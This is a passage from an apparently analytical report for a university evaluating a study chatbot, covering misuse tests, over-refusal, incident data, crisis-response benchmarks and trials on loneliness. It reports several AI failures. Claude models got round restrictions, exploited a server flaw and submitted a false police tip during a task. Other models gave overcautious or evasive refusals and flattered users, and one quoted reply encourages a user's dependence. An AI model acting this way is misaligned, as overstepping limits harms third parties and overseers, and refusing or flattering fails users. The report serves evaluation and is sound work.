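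The choice of harmless requests matters as much as their number. Almost any chatbot will explain photosynthesis, so the informative requests are those that resemble misuse: a pharmacology student asking what dose of a drug is fatal, a history student asking how a fascist party wrote its leaflets, or someone pasting in the abuse she has received and asking for help reporting it. Many people across a university's departments could write such requests, and they would probably think of some that a developer's testers did not.

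### When a refusal does harm

A wrongful refusal usually wastes a few minutes of a student's time, but it can do much more harm if she is in distress. If she writes that she can't see the point of going on, and the chatbot replies that it cannot discuss the subject, a misuse test might count that as a success because the model produced nothing dangerous. Yet she has told someone, possibly for the first time, and been turned away. Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, an organisation that specialises in online crisis support, on how its models should respond to talk of self-harm, partly so that Claude would not refuse to engage or misread what the user meant. The quality of a chatbot's crisis replies is a matter for separate wellbeing tests, but the misuse team can at least avoid making its filters so strict that no such reply reaches the student.

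Refusals may also affect some groups more than others. Students of medicine, law and criminology have more reason than most to ask about poisons, violence and fraud, and victims of abuse have to describe it to get help. Even if the average refusal rate is 1%, the rate for these groups could be much higher. A student who is turned away may go to a public chatbot with weaker safeguards and no link to the counselling service.

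Newer models do not reliably become less overcautious. Anthropic's summary of its tests on Claude Sonnet 5.5 covers about 4,100 simulated sessions, which another model reviewed for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. Sonnet 5.5 did better than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, on seven of them. The two models did about equally well on the eighth, which was giving evasive or overcautious answers about sensitive political and social subjects. Sonnet 5.5 gave such answers a little more often than most of Anthropic's recent models. Safeguards outside the model can also change. In June 2026 Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that Claude Fable 5 users might meet more false positives, or harmless requests treated as harmful, while it refined its classifiers against new threats.

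In the same exchange Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and agreed to make visible the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with building advanced AI models. If a safeguard quietly gives a student a worse answer, the tester may record no refusal, and the over-refusal rate will look lower than it is. The university should ask its supplier whether any safeguard can change a reply without notifying the user.

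### How much recorded harm comes from misuse?

Because tests cover only requests that somebody thought of, it also helps to look at incident records, which show what has gone wrong outside the laboratory, or at least what has become public. The most detailed analysis of incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, is *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) from Carnegie Mellon University. They combined two public databases and manually selected the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault.

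Two of the researchers practised on a random tenth of the cases, sorted the rest independently, and met to settle every disagreement. They recorded up to two harms and two affected groups for each incident, along with every cause that seemed to apply. When a report didn't make the outcome clear, they assumed the worst. In one case, a chatbot had persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they assumed that the decision had been wrong and the owner had suffered badly.

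Malicious use was the most common cause, with 198 incidents, or about 40%. Li and colleagues use that term only for bad actors who use AI to help harm others, so it is narrower than misuse, which can mean any harmful or forbidden use. Another 80 incidents involved "undisclosed or unwelcome use", where someone used AI for work that a human was expected to do, as when students cheat. Some of those broke a rule and some did not, and a few incidents may have both labels. Misuse in the wider sense therefore accounts for between 40% and 56% of the collection.

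Most of the people harmed had not been using the AI system. The most frequent harm was impersonation and identity theft, which appeared in 108 incidents. Much of the malicious use involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. Criminals imitated company executives to steal money, and others made pornographic images of people without their knowledge. When AI harmed its users, the most common cause was hallucination, where a system presents false information as fact.

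These proportions do not apply directly to a study assistant. Malicious use was the leading cause for images, audio and video, but hallucination was prominent among text systems. Where Li and colleagues could identify the tool behind fake nude images, it was built on an openly available model, which a student could run without using the university's service. For a campus text chatbot, false statements may well be a more common problem than malicious use.

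The AI Incident Database, one of the two collections that Li and colleagues drew on, also sorts its incidents into the seven domains of the MIT repository. Malicious actors and misuse is the largest domain, with 283 of 988 incidents, or 29%. Failures and limitations of AI systems follow with 261, then discrimination and toxicity with 219, misinformation with 109, and privacy and security with 76. The share for misuse is lower than in the Carnegie Mellon study partly because the database covers every kind of AI, including systems that are hard to use for impersonating an executive. A program sorted the incidents, so the exact numbers deserve less trust than those from two people who discuss each case.

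### What the counts leave out

The five largest domains in the database add up to 948 incidents. That leaves at most 40, or 4%, for the other two domains, which are human-computer interaction (including emotional dependence) and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Of the 499 incidents in the Carnegie Mellon data, only two involved environmental harm, one addiction and one over-reliance.

This does not show that such harms are rare. Both of Li and colleagues' sources define an incident as a single event, and one specifies that it must be sudden. If a student gradually stops seeing friends, there is no date on which an incident occurred. If a data centre draws a little more water each month, there is no particular day for a reporter to write about, and nobody can trace the shortage to one prompt or one university. In the preprint of their study, Li and colleagues add that slow harms, such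 as isolation, psychological addiction and weaker critical thinking, may fall largely on users. If so, the finding that AI mostly harms bystanders partly results from how the databases define an incident.

Publicity distorts the record further. Li and colleagues expect it to contain too many deepfakes, which make good stories, and too few failures during development, which companies have little reason to disclose. People also hide some kinds of use. The study found only four incidents of cheating or plagiarism in its worldwide collection, though many universities could probably find that many in a single department in one term.

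The counts can also mislead about grave misuse, because they give no weight to severity. Within the database's misuse domain, 193 incidents involve fraud or manipulation, 84 involve large-scale disinformation or surveillance, and about six involve cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. Developers still have good reason to test for this last group, because one such incident could do more damage than all 193 cases of fraud and manipulation. Nobody knows how many billions of harmless conversations took place alongside the database's 988 incidents, so the university cannot use the record to estimate how likely any of them is to happen on its campus.

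### Harm without a misuser

The layers described so far mostly monitor the user. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers cases in which the user had done nothing wrong. It describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude on real websites and systems: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms it should not have, getting round a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool.

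In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a murder tip form on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved killings. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), this happened on 18 July, while the model was working on an assignment to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," as quoted in Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), and left the name and contact fields empty.

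The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Anthropic judges that the cases it has found so far had "minimal real-world impact". That seems right for this case, but because the police site's spam handling stopped the tip. A more detailed false tip might have reached a detective or a family.

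Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task as given. It considers them much less serious than earlier incidents in 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic found that Claude had tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet in those incidents. After the October cases, the company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and monitoring. According to a summary on PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum, Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. The company also concedes that people give models vague tasks every day.

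Misuse testing would not necessarily have caught any of this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, from nine months before the false tip, covers the model's safeguards, its behaviour when working autonomously and its potential for misuse in making dangerous weapons. The assignment in July contained no harmful request for a safeguard to block.

The tests the university needs depend largely on what the chatbot can do. A chatbot that only writes text cannot submit a form to the police. If the university later lets it book rooms, send e-mails or fill in applications for extensions, testers will also need to check whether it stops when given an innocent task that it cannot complete within the rules. They should use a copy of the system that is not connected to the real one.

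### What a clean result establishes

Suppose the university's testers send 300 harmful requests and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, all 300 would fail about 5% of the time, so the testers can be roughly 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. With 120 attempts a week, a rate just under 1% would still mean about one success a week. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000 with the same confidence, they would need about 3,000 requests without a success.

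Even that calculation assumes that the test requests resemble the ones students will actually send. A fixed list of prompts doesn't test what happens when a determined abuser adapts after a refusal. The result also applies only to one version of the model, with one set of instructions and filters. If the developer replaces the model in January, results from an October test no longer describe the product students are using, and the university should run both the harmful and the harmless requests again.

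Within those limits, a clean result combined with a low refusal rate on harmless requests is decent evidence that the chatbot will seldom help with the kinds of abuse on the list and will not obstruct ordinary work. It provides no information about water or electricity use, and almost none about loneliness, because users can become lonelier without making any forbidden requests.

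## Choosing wellbeing measures and testing how the tool behaves

To find out whether a chatbot makes students lonelier, the university has to ask the students. Psychologists have short, well-tested questionnaires for this. Before the launch, the university can test how the chatbot replies to someone who is lonely or in distress, though it can't yet measure the chatbot's effects on students.

### What to measure

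One part of wellbeing can improve while another gets worse. A student might enjoy her evenings with the chatbot and be in a good mood, but see less and less of her friends. The table gives one widely used questionnaire for each part.

| Part of wellbeing | Questionnaire | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary mood | Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS) | Rate how "enthusiastic" or "upset" you feel right now |
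| Life satisfaction | Satisfaction With Life Scale | "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" |
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale, three-question version | "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" |
| Depressive symptoms | Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) | How often "little interest or pleasure in doing things" has bothered you in the past two weeks |
| Social contact | Lubben Social Network Scale | How many friends you see or hear from at least once a month |
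| Autonomy | Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale | "I feel a sense of choice and freedom in the things I undertake" |

The right measure depends on the harm in question. If the university fears that students will give up company for the chatbot, it needs to measure both loneliness and social contact, because how lonely students feel doesn't always match how many friends they have. Life satisfaction depends on money, health and exam results, so a study assistant would probably change it very little in one term. Mood changes by the hour, so researchers often ask people about it on their phones several times a day.

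Some of the questionnaires need adapting. James Lubben designed his scale for older adults, so a diary question about how long they spent with other people yesterday might suit students better. The autonomy scale doesn't mention AI, so the university could add a question about, for example, how often a student asks the chatbot before forming a view. The ninth question of the PHQ-9 is about thoughts of death or self-harm. A university that includes it must have someone ready to read the answers and respond the same day. Otherwise it should use the eight-question version, which omits that question.

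Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. The short loneliness scale runs from 3 to 9. Suppose the chatbot raised the scores of 2% of its 24,000 weekly users by three points and left the rest unchanged. The average would rise by only 0.06 points, even though 480 students had become much lonelier. The university should also count how many students got substantially worse.

In 2020 IEEE, the engineers' professional body, published IEEE 7010, a wellbeing standard for AI. It covers twelve domains, including mood, life satisfaction, health, work, community and the environment. An organisation following the standard identifies whom the system affects, chooses indicators for them, collects data, uses the results to improve the system, and repeats the process. This helps guard against measuring only what is convenient. But the standard sets no pass mark, and many of its indicators come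 from surveys of whole populations, which would not show the effect of one university's chatbot.

### Why usage figures are a poor substitute

The university will have usage data from the first day, but this data can't show whether students are benefiting. Three hours with the chatbot could mean that an essay is due or that a student has nobody else to talk to. Return visits are also ambiguous, and a good study assistant might even reduce them by teaching a student something well enough that she doesn't need to ask again. Heavy use late at night is a good reason to ask how a student is doing, but it doesn't show whether she is struggling.

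User ratings are closer to what matters, but they record how a reply felt at the time, and usually only a minority of users give them. They also reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. A student who asks whether to drop out, for example, may give her highest rating to the reply that agrees with what she already thinks. In April 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model conspicuously flattering, and later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. Anthropic's researchers have also found that users tend to rate potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others.

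### How a scripted test works

In a scripted test, testers send the model prepared messages and grade its replies. The messages may be fixed, or a second AI model may play the user and improvise. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) used fixed messages to test 25 models on conversations about suicide and self-harm. They work at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers.

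Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote 718 conversations from scenarios covering 23 kinds of situation, including suicidal thoughts, suicide planning, psychosis, eating disorders and the period after a suicide attempt. Nearly all the conversations have three user messages, and the rest have one. The model being tested writes a new reply to each message, but the user's messages are fixed in advance and don't change in response.

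Each conversation has a rubric that lists what a good reply should do and gives each item a weight from 1 to 20. An AI model drafted most of the rubrics from the clinicians' notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted items and added 1,731 of their own. Three other AI models read the conversation and mark each item as met or not met in the tested model's final reply, and the majority decides. Rein and colleagues chose these three from 455 possible panels because their marks best matched those of three clinicians on a sample of 75 conversations.

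A reply's score is the weight of the rubric items it meets, divided by the total weight. Suppose a student who has just failed an exam writes that everyone would be better off without her. A shortened rubric might give 20 points for recognising that she may be suicidal, 18 for naming a crisis line she can use, 12 for asking whether she is safe now and 10 for suggesting someone who could be with her tonight. A reply that recognises the danger and asks about her safety, but suggests neither a crisis line nor someone to be with her, earns 32 of 60 points, or 53%. The model's overall score is the average across all conversations, each run three times.

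### How models handle a crisis

Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest on DistressBench, at 88.4%. The median model scored 71.4%, and Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick scored lowest, at 41.2%. Meta owns a large stake in Scale AI, which is a possible conflict of interest, although Meta's models came both first and last.

The models rarely wrote anything dangerous. The median model met 94.5% of the items on avoiding harmful content, but only 46.0% of those on de-escalation, or calming the situation. Of the replies that met every item on recognising the crisis, 35.3% missed at least one item on directing the user to help.

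*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, TIME, October 2026) reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to resources. The DistressBench figures support a milder claim. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations in which a model had recognised the crisis but missed an item on help. In 94.5% of them, the model offered some route to a human being, and the usual fault was incomplete or generic guidance. The other 5.5% offered no route, and in about a fifth of the longer conversations the model mentioned a route earlier but left it out of its final reply.

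Long replies have an advantage in this kind of test because they have more chances to meet an item. Muse Spark 1.2's median reply was 747 words, against 320 for the typical model, and a simple adjustment for length moves it from first place to seventh. That adjustment may be too harsh, since it takes words to name a crisis line and explain what to do until someone answers, but a student in distress may not read such a long reply.

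One model in the study returned no text in 7.5% of the conversations, apparently because of a filter. The filter blocked 34.2% of the conversations in which the user grew more agitated, but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

Chatbots have more trouble responding to crises that users don't state plainly. Mpathic, a company that tests chatbots, used 300 role plays by 50 clinicians to test replies about suicide and a separate set to test replies about eating disorders. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than eating disorders, where the signs can look like dieting or discipline. On a campus, a request for a strict meal plan before exams could come from an athlete or from someone with an eating disorder.

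### What developers report about their own models

In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, and published before-and-after scores in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). One of the three tests concerned emotional reliance, which is attachment to a chatbot that displaces other people or ordinary activities. The first two columns of figures show how often an automated grader judged that the replies complied with OpenAI's guidelines. The last column shows the results of clinicians' comparison of the new model with the older GPT-4o.

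| Subject of the conversation | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 | Reduction in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

For each test, OpenAI chose more than 1,000 difficult conversations that were likely to draw out a bad reply. Such conversations are a tiny part of ChatGPT's traffic, so the first row does not mean that most people with symptoms of psychosis were getting bad replies in August. OpenAI estimated that the update cut non-compliant replies in ordinary use by 65% to 80%.

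The clinicians found much smaller improvements than the automated grader did. On psychosis, for instance, the automated failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, while the clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies. The two comparisons use different older models, so the gap doesn't prove that the grader was too lenient. There is still reason for caution because OpenAI uses the same written guides to teach the model and to judge it. A model can get better at following a guide without improving on whatever the guide left out.

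Experts also disagree about what a good reply is. OpenAI's clinicians reached the same verdict on a reply between 71% and 77% of the time, while random verdicts would match about half the time. The 97% for emotional reliance therefore can't mean that nearly every expert would approve of nearly every reply. In DistressBench, clinicians agreed least about whether a reply had recognised the crisis, because they had not settled whether it must name the distress or could simply respond with understanding. A university's counsellors could disagree in the same way, and it would be better for them to discuss this before the tests than after a student complains.

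Newer scores do not continue the 2025 series. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable because the policies, graders and conversations change. In that card, GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six tests for users under 18, including one on emotional reliance. The largest gains were in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. These results are relevant to the few first-years who are 17, but the tests apply stricter limits on emotional reliance than OpenAI sets for adults. The card and OpenAI's October update on two related models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also cover mental-health tests with simulated users.

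A good score can also depend on instructions that a buyer never receives. Anthropic runs its tests on suicide and self-harm without the system prompt (standing instructions for how a model should behave in a particular product) to see the model's own tendencies. It found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some discussions of these topics, and largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat site. With Mythos 5.1, it again found that the site's safety instructions improved the replies. If the university builds its own chat page on a bought model, it shouldn't assume that the model comes with those instructions.

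### Attachment that builds over a conversation

Users rarely declare an attachment to a chatbot in their first message. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) simulated how one might develop by having an AI model play four invented users. One was Jamie, a 22-year-old computer science student who starts by asking about a homework assignment. Over up to 12 turns, the user increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, expressed affection for it, relied on it for decisions, or did all three. In a control version, the same user did none of these things. Two AI judges scored each of the chatbot's replies from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the attachment.

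The study covers 800 conversations with eight models that were free to use in April 2026. The main judge's average scores ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older, fast version of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.26, GPT-5 0.40 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.82. One reply from Grok 4.1 Fast to a user who was coming to depend on it began, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments." A lonely student could easily take that as a reason not to see a counsellor.

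The two judges ranked the models in almost the same order but disagreed on how far apart they were. The worst model was 7.1 times as encouraging as the best by the main judge's scores and 2.4 times by the second judge's, so the sevenfold figure is not reliable. Singh and colleagues had planned 24 comparisons between a growing attachment and the control, and the judges reached opposite conclusions on 10 of them. The second judge, GPT-5.2, hardly ever gave a 0, which left less room for scores to rise. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, also played the users and might have favoured other Claude models, but GPT-5.2's similar ranking is evidence against this, so the order of the models deserves some trust.

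Models from the same company scored similarly regardless of size, but scores differed widely between companies. Singh and colleagues infer that the differences come from how each company trains its models to behave, so a supplier may be able to change this behaviour if a customer asks.

A study published in Nature Medicine in August 2026 applied a similar method to users with psychological vulnerabilities such as depression, mania, psychosis and obsessive-compulsive disorder. The researchers simulated 30 kinds of user in 810 conversations with nine models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Llama. According to the University of Oxford, which led the work with University College London and the UK AI Security Institute, concerning behaviour was widespread but much reduced in newer models.

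The danger often grew gradually, as replies that seemed supportive made the problem worse. For example, someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may ask again and again whether she has made a terrible mistake, and each kind reassurance can strengthen the urge to ask. When the researchers replaced a single concerning reply early in a conversation, the later exchanges became safer. This suggests that deployers could help by using a filter or an instruction to change replies early, well before the conversation looks like an emergency. The simulated users deliberately pressured the models, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

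Even these conversations are short compared with those of a student who talks to the chatbot every evening for a year. Those in the Nature Medicine study ran to ten turns at most, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations, on a difficult test set that it wrote itself. Rein and colleagues got a worse result when trained testers tried to make Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite misbehave in 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each. The testers recorded at least one violation in 18 of them, most often sycophancy. Neither result is much help in judging a tool that remembers what a student told it last month, and testers have hardly begun to simulate that kind of memory.

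### Good replies and good outcomes

All these tests grade the model's replies, and a good reply may not lead to a good outcome. A chatbot can give a student the right phone number, but she may not call it. It can also keep every boundary in the CoMPASS rubric and encourage her to see her friends, yet still take up her evenings because it explains statistics so well. Rein and colleagues do not claim that their scores predict real-world harm. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article in a mental-health journal, argues that researchers cannot judge a chatbot's safety from transcripts alone and should also measure what happens to the people who use it.

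The tests are more useful for catching bad replies. If a chatbot tells a suicidal student to keep her plans from her family, the university doesn't need a survey to know that something is wrong. It should therefore treat a bad result as a reason to delay the launch, and a good one as permission to run a small trial with real students.

The university will also need some scenarios of its own. The crisis services in DistressBench are American, and no public test includes the university's counselling service, its opening hours or the number that students should ring when it is closed. Counsellors and students could write 50 scenarios in a few afternoons, including a dozen that begin with homework and turn personal only after twenty messages. The university should run each scenario several times on the finished chat page, with its own instructions and filters switched on, and have both counsellors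 and an automated grader assess the replies. If two counsellors disagree about a reply, they should write down why, because the same question will come up with the next version of the model.

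## What trials show about effects on users

Once students were using the chatbot, the university could ask them how lonely they felt and compare the heavy users with the rest. The results would be hard to interpret, because lonely people may seek out chatbots. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang discusses a survey of 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. She says that in many cases people feel lonelier when they use AI to meet social needs. She may be right, but the survey results would have been much the same if the loneliest people had simply used the service most.

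### Letting chance decide

A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning access to the chatbot at random. If the university tossed a coin for each of 8,000 students, the two groups would contain roughly equal numbers of shy and homesick students. If one group was lonelier at the end of term by more than chance could explain, the chatbot would be the likely cause. The comparison has to include everyone in each group, even students who had access and never opened the chatbot. Leaving them out would reintroduce the problem, since students who ignore a chatbot probably differ from those who use it every night.

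A comparison group also helps identify changes that would have happened anyway. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run mostly by staff of the UK AI Security Institute. About 6% to 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short tests for depression or anxiety in the weeks after asking a chatbot for personal advice. The rate was about the same among people who had only chatted to the AI about their hobbies, so the advice was probably not the cause.

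Researchers usually express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is small, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile of loneliness scores to about the 54th. Because the effect is an average, it could also come from a few students changing a lot.

### After one conversation

The most encouraging results come from short conversations. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports several studies of companion chatbots. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*, people felt significantly less lonely after 15 minutes with a friendly, empathetic chatbot, and the relief was similar to that from talking to another person. A chatbot instructed to be helpful but not empathetic reduced loneliness only a little, and one instructed to be useless had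 no effect, so the relief didn't come just from typing for 15 minutes. In another study, people who talked to the friendly chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week also reported feeling less lonely.

This is decent evidence that a chatbot can ease loneliness for a while, but weaker evidence about whether a student who chats with one every evening will be less lonely a couple of months later.

Luettgau and colleagues recruited a representative sample of 2,302 British adults for a single 20-minute conversation with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, each with a slightly different version of the chatbot. A ninth group talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered a follow-up survey two to three weeks later.

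By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also received some suggestions. More than 60% followed the advice even when the problem was severe or the suggested action had serious consequences. People were slightly more likely to follow it when the chatbot had their personal details, which is relevant to any university considering connecting its chatbot to student records.

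The advice didn't make people any happier than a chat about hobbies. Right after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group on a scale that combined ten questionnaires, probably in part because the hobby group had cheered up. At the follow-up, the gap had shrunk to 0.02, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so any lasting difference is probably small. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how they would have fared without one.

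The trial also had a safeguard that most products lack. A second model checked every reply and replaced potentially harmful ones before participants saw them. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (0.96%) would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. Instructing GPT-4o to put safety first made no measurable difference to the rate. At that rate, if 24,000 students each had one such conversation with an unfiltered chatbot, about 230 would get a potentially harmful reply. The real number could be much lower, because most students will be asking about coursework and newer models may do better.

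### Weeks of daily conversations

The largest trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), had the worst results. The researchers asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. Those who had the conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood, and ate dinner alone more often. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) puts the sample at 12,365 people and adds that participants generally found the conversations pleasant, so the researchers would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had relied on user ratings.

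Fréget and colleagues wrote in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the plan they published before the trial began, that the effect could go either way. Talking to an AI might help people sort out their worries or encourage them to dwell on them. It might also make people readier to see friends, or give them a substitute for doing so. After the trial, Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations may have reinforced grievances or prolonged rumination, leaving people a little less inclined to go out or call somebody.

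The main weakness is that the comparison group did nothing new, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of spending time on one's problems every day for a month. Keeping a diary might have had the same effect. The researchers never saw the conversations, which protected people's privacy but means nobody can check what the chatbots said. The trial was also large enough to detect changes that hardly anyone would notice in themselves, so it gives better evidence that the effect was adverse than that it was important.

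In the spring of 2025, Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a trial that gave all 981 participants a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-4o for four weeks. Participants were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to talk about personal subjects, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Because the trial had no group without a chatbot, it can't show that ChatGPT makes its users lonely, though people often cite it as evidence of this.

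The first version of the abstract reported that voice chatbots seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text chatbots, though less so among heavy users, and that personal conversations slightly increased loneliness. The revised abstract drops these claims and reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions.

Both versions report that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes. But the trial didn't randomly assign how much people used it, so on this point it is no better evidence than a survey. A participant who was having a bad month might have talked to the chatbot more for that reason.

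A smaller trial is more relevant to a university because its 296 participants were in their first semester at one. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, Ruo-Ning Li, a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia, and her colleagues randomly assigned them to three groups for two weeks. Students in the first group messaged Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed to be an ideal supportive friend. Students in the second each exchanged messages with a fellow first-year they had never met, and those in the third wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

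Only the students with a human partner became less lonely. Thomas reports in *Texting a random stranger better for loneliness than talking to a chatbot* that their loneliness fell by about 9%, compared with about 2% for students who used the chatbot or the journal. The chatbot, Sam, improved students' mood more than the journal did and expressed more empathy than the human partners. Li suspects that students also needed the chance to give support, which they could not do with a chatbot. She and her colleagues caution that they did not find that chatbots make people lonelier, and that someone with few chances to meet people might benefit more from a chatbot than a student would.

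In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 adults spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. Overall, Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

Participants who wanted company more tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported that it had a greater impact on their social lives. This is worth following up, but the main measure of impact included both helpful and harmful changes. Participants also weren't randomly assigned to see Replika as humanlike, so this finding has the same limitation as the usage finding from MIT.

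### Taking the chatbot away

All these trials asked people to talk to a chatbot, usually about themselves, whereas the university plans to offer help with coursework. The trial closest to that use is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested the effect of taking AI away from people who already used it. The 625 participants were American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and 84.4% used it most often for productivity. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for 14 days in one group and for one day in the other.

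Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the comparison group. These participants also saw more people in person and felt better supported, while working almost the same number of hours as the comparison group. Some described asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. The group's mood and broader wellbeing did not change measurably. Two weeks after the block ended, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the comparison group, although only 442 people answered that survey.

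If this is right, a chatbot can make people slightly lonelier even if they never confide in it, because they stop asking each other for help. For example, a student who has the chatbot explain a statistics problem doesn't ask her neighbour to explain it.

The 0.10 result is only just statistically significant, with a plausible range of about 0.01 to 0.19. Dropout was also uneven, with 85.9% of the 14-day group finishing the study compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. This weakens a randomised trial because chance no longer decides who is in the final comparison. For instance, if contented people in the one-day group got bored and left, those who remained would look lonelier, and the benefit of giving up AI would look bigger than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar results in a separate analysis that adjusted for dropout, but the adjustment could only use what they knew about the people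 who left.

All participants also knew which group they were in. People who have agreed to give up AI for two weeks may expect to see more of their friends, and may make an effort to do so.

### Following people for a year

Most trials end within a month. Evidence on longer-term effects comes from observational studies, in which researchers follow people who choose how much to use a chatbot.

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 people for twelve months, according to 404 Media. They found that people who felt emotionally isolated later used chatbots more for company, and that people who used chatbots more for company felt more isolated four months later. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls the first finding intuitive and the second more surprising. Because the study tracked which came first, it is better evidence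 than a one-off survey, but it can't rule out a third cause. For example, a breakup in October might lead a student to start talking to a chatbot that month and leave her most isolated in February, even if the chatbot had no effect.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and tried to survey them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so. Those who were still heavily engaged spent slightly less time with other people and had slightly lower wellbeing, even after the researchers adjusted for wellbeing at the start. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so the study can't show whether heavy chatbot use began before or after people started spending less time with others.

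The bigger problem is that only 439 people, or 37%, came back. Many of the rest had left Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. The heaviest users and the people with the highest wellbeing were the least likely to return.

Dropout of this kind can easily change a result. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 chatbot users became much lonelier over a year. If a fifth of them answered the second survey, and two-fifths of everyone else did, the researchers would hear from 40 people who had become much lonelier and 320 who had not. The rate would appear to be 11% when it was 20%. If the lonelier people had instead been more likely to answer because they had more time, the survey would have overstated the rate.

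Zhang and colleagues used a standard correction, which estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results accordingly. They acknowledge that it cannot fully account for differences they didn't record. Self-selection would be a problem even if everybody had come back. All 1,182 people had chosen Character.AI and used it for more than a month, so the study included nobody who had tried it, disliked it and left.

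### How small an effect each trial could detect

A trial that finds no effect may have been too small to find one. For two groups of equal size, there is a simple approximation:

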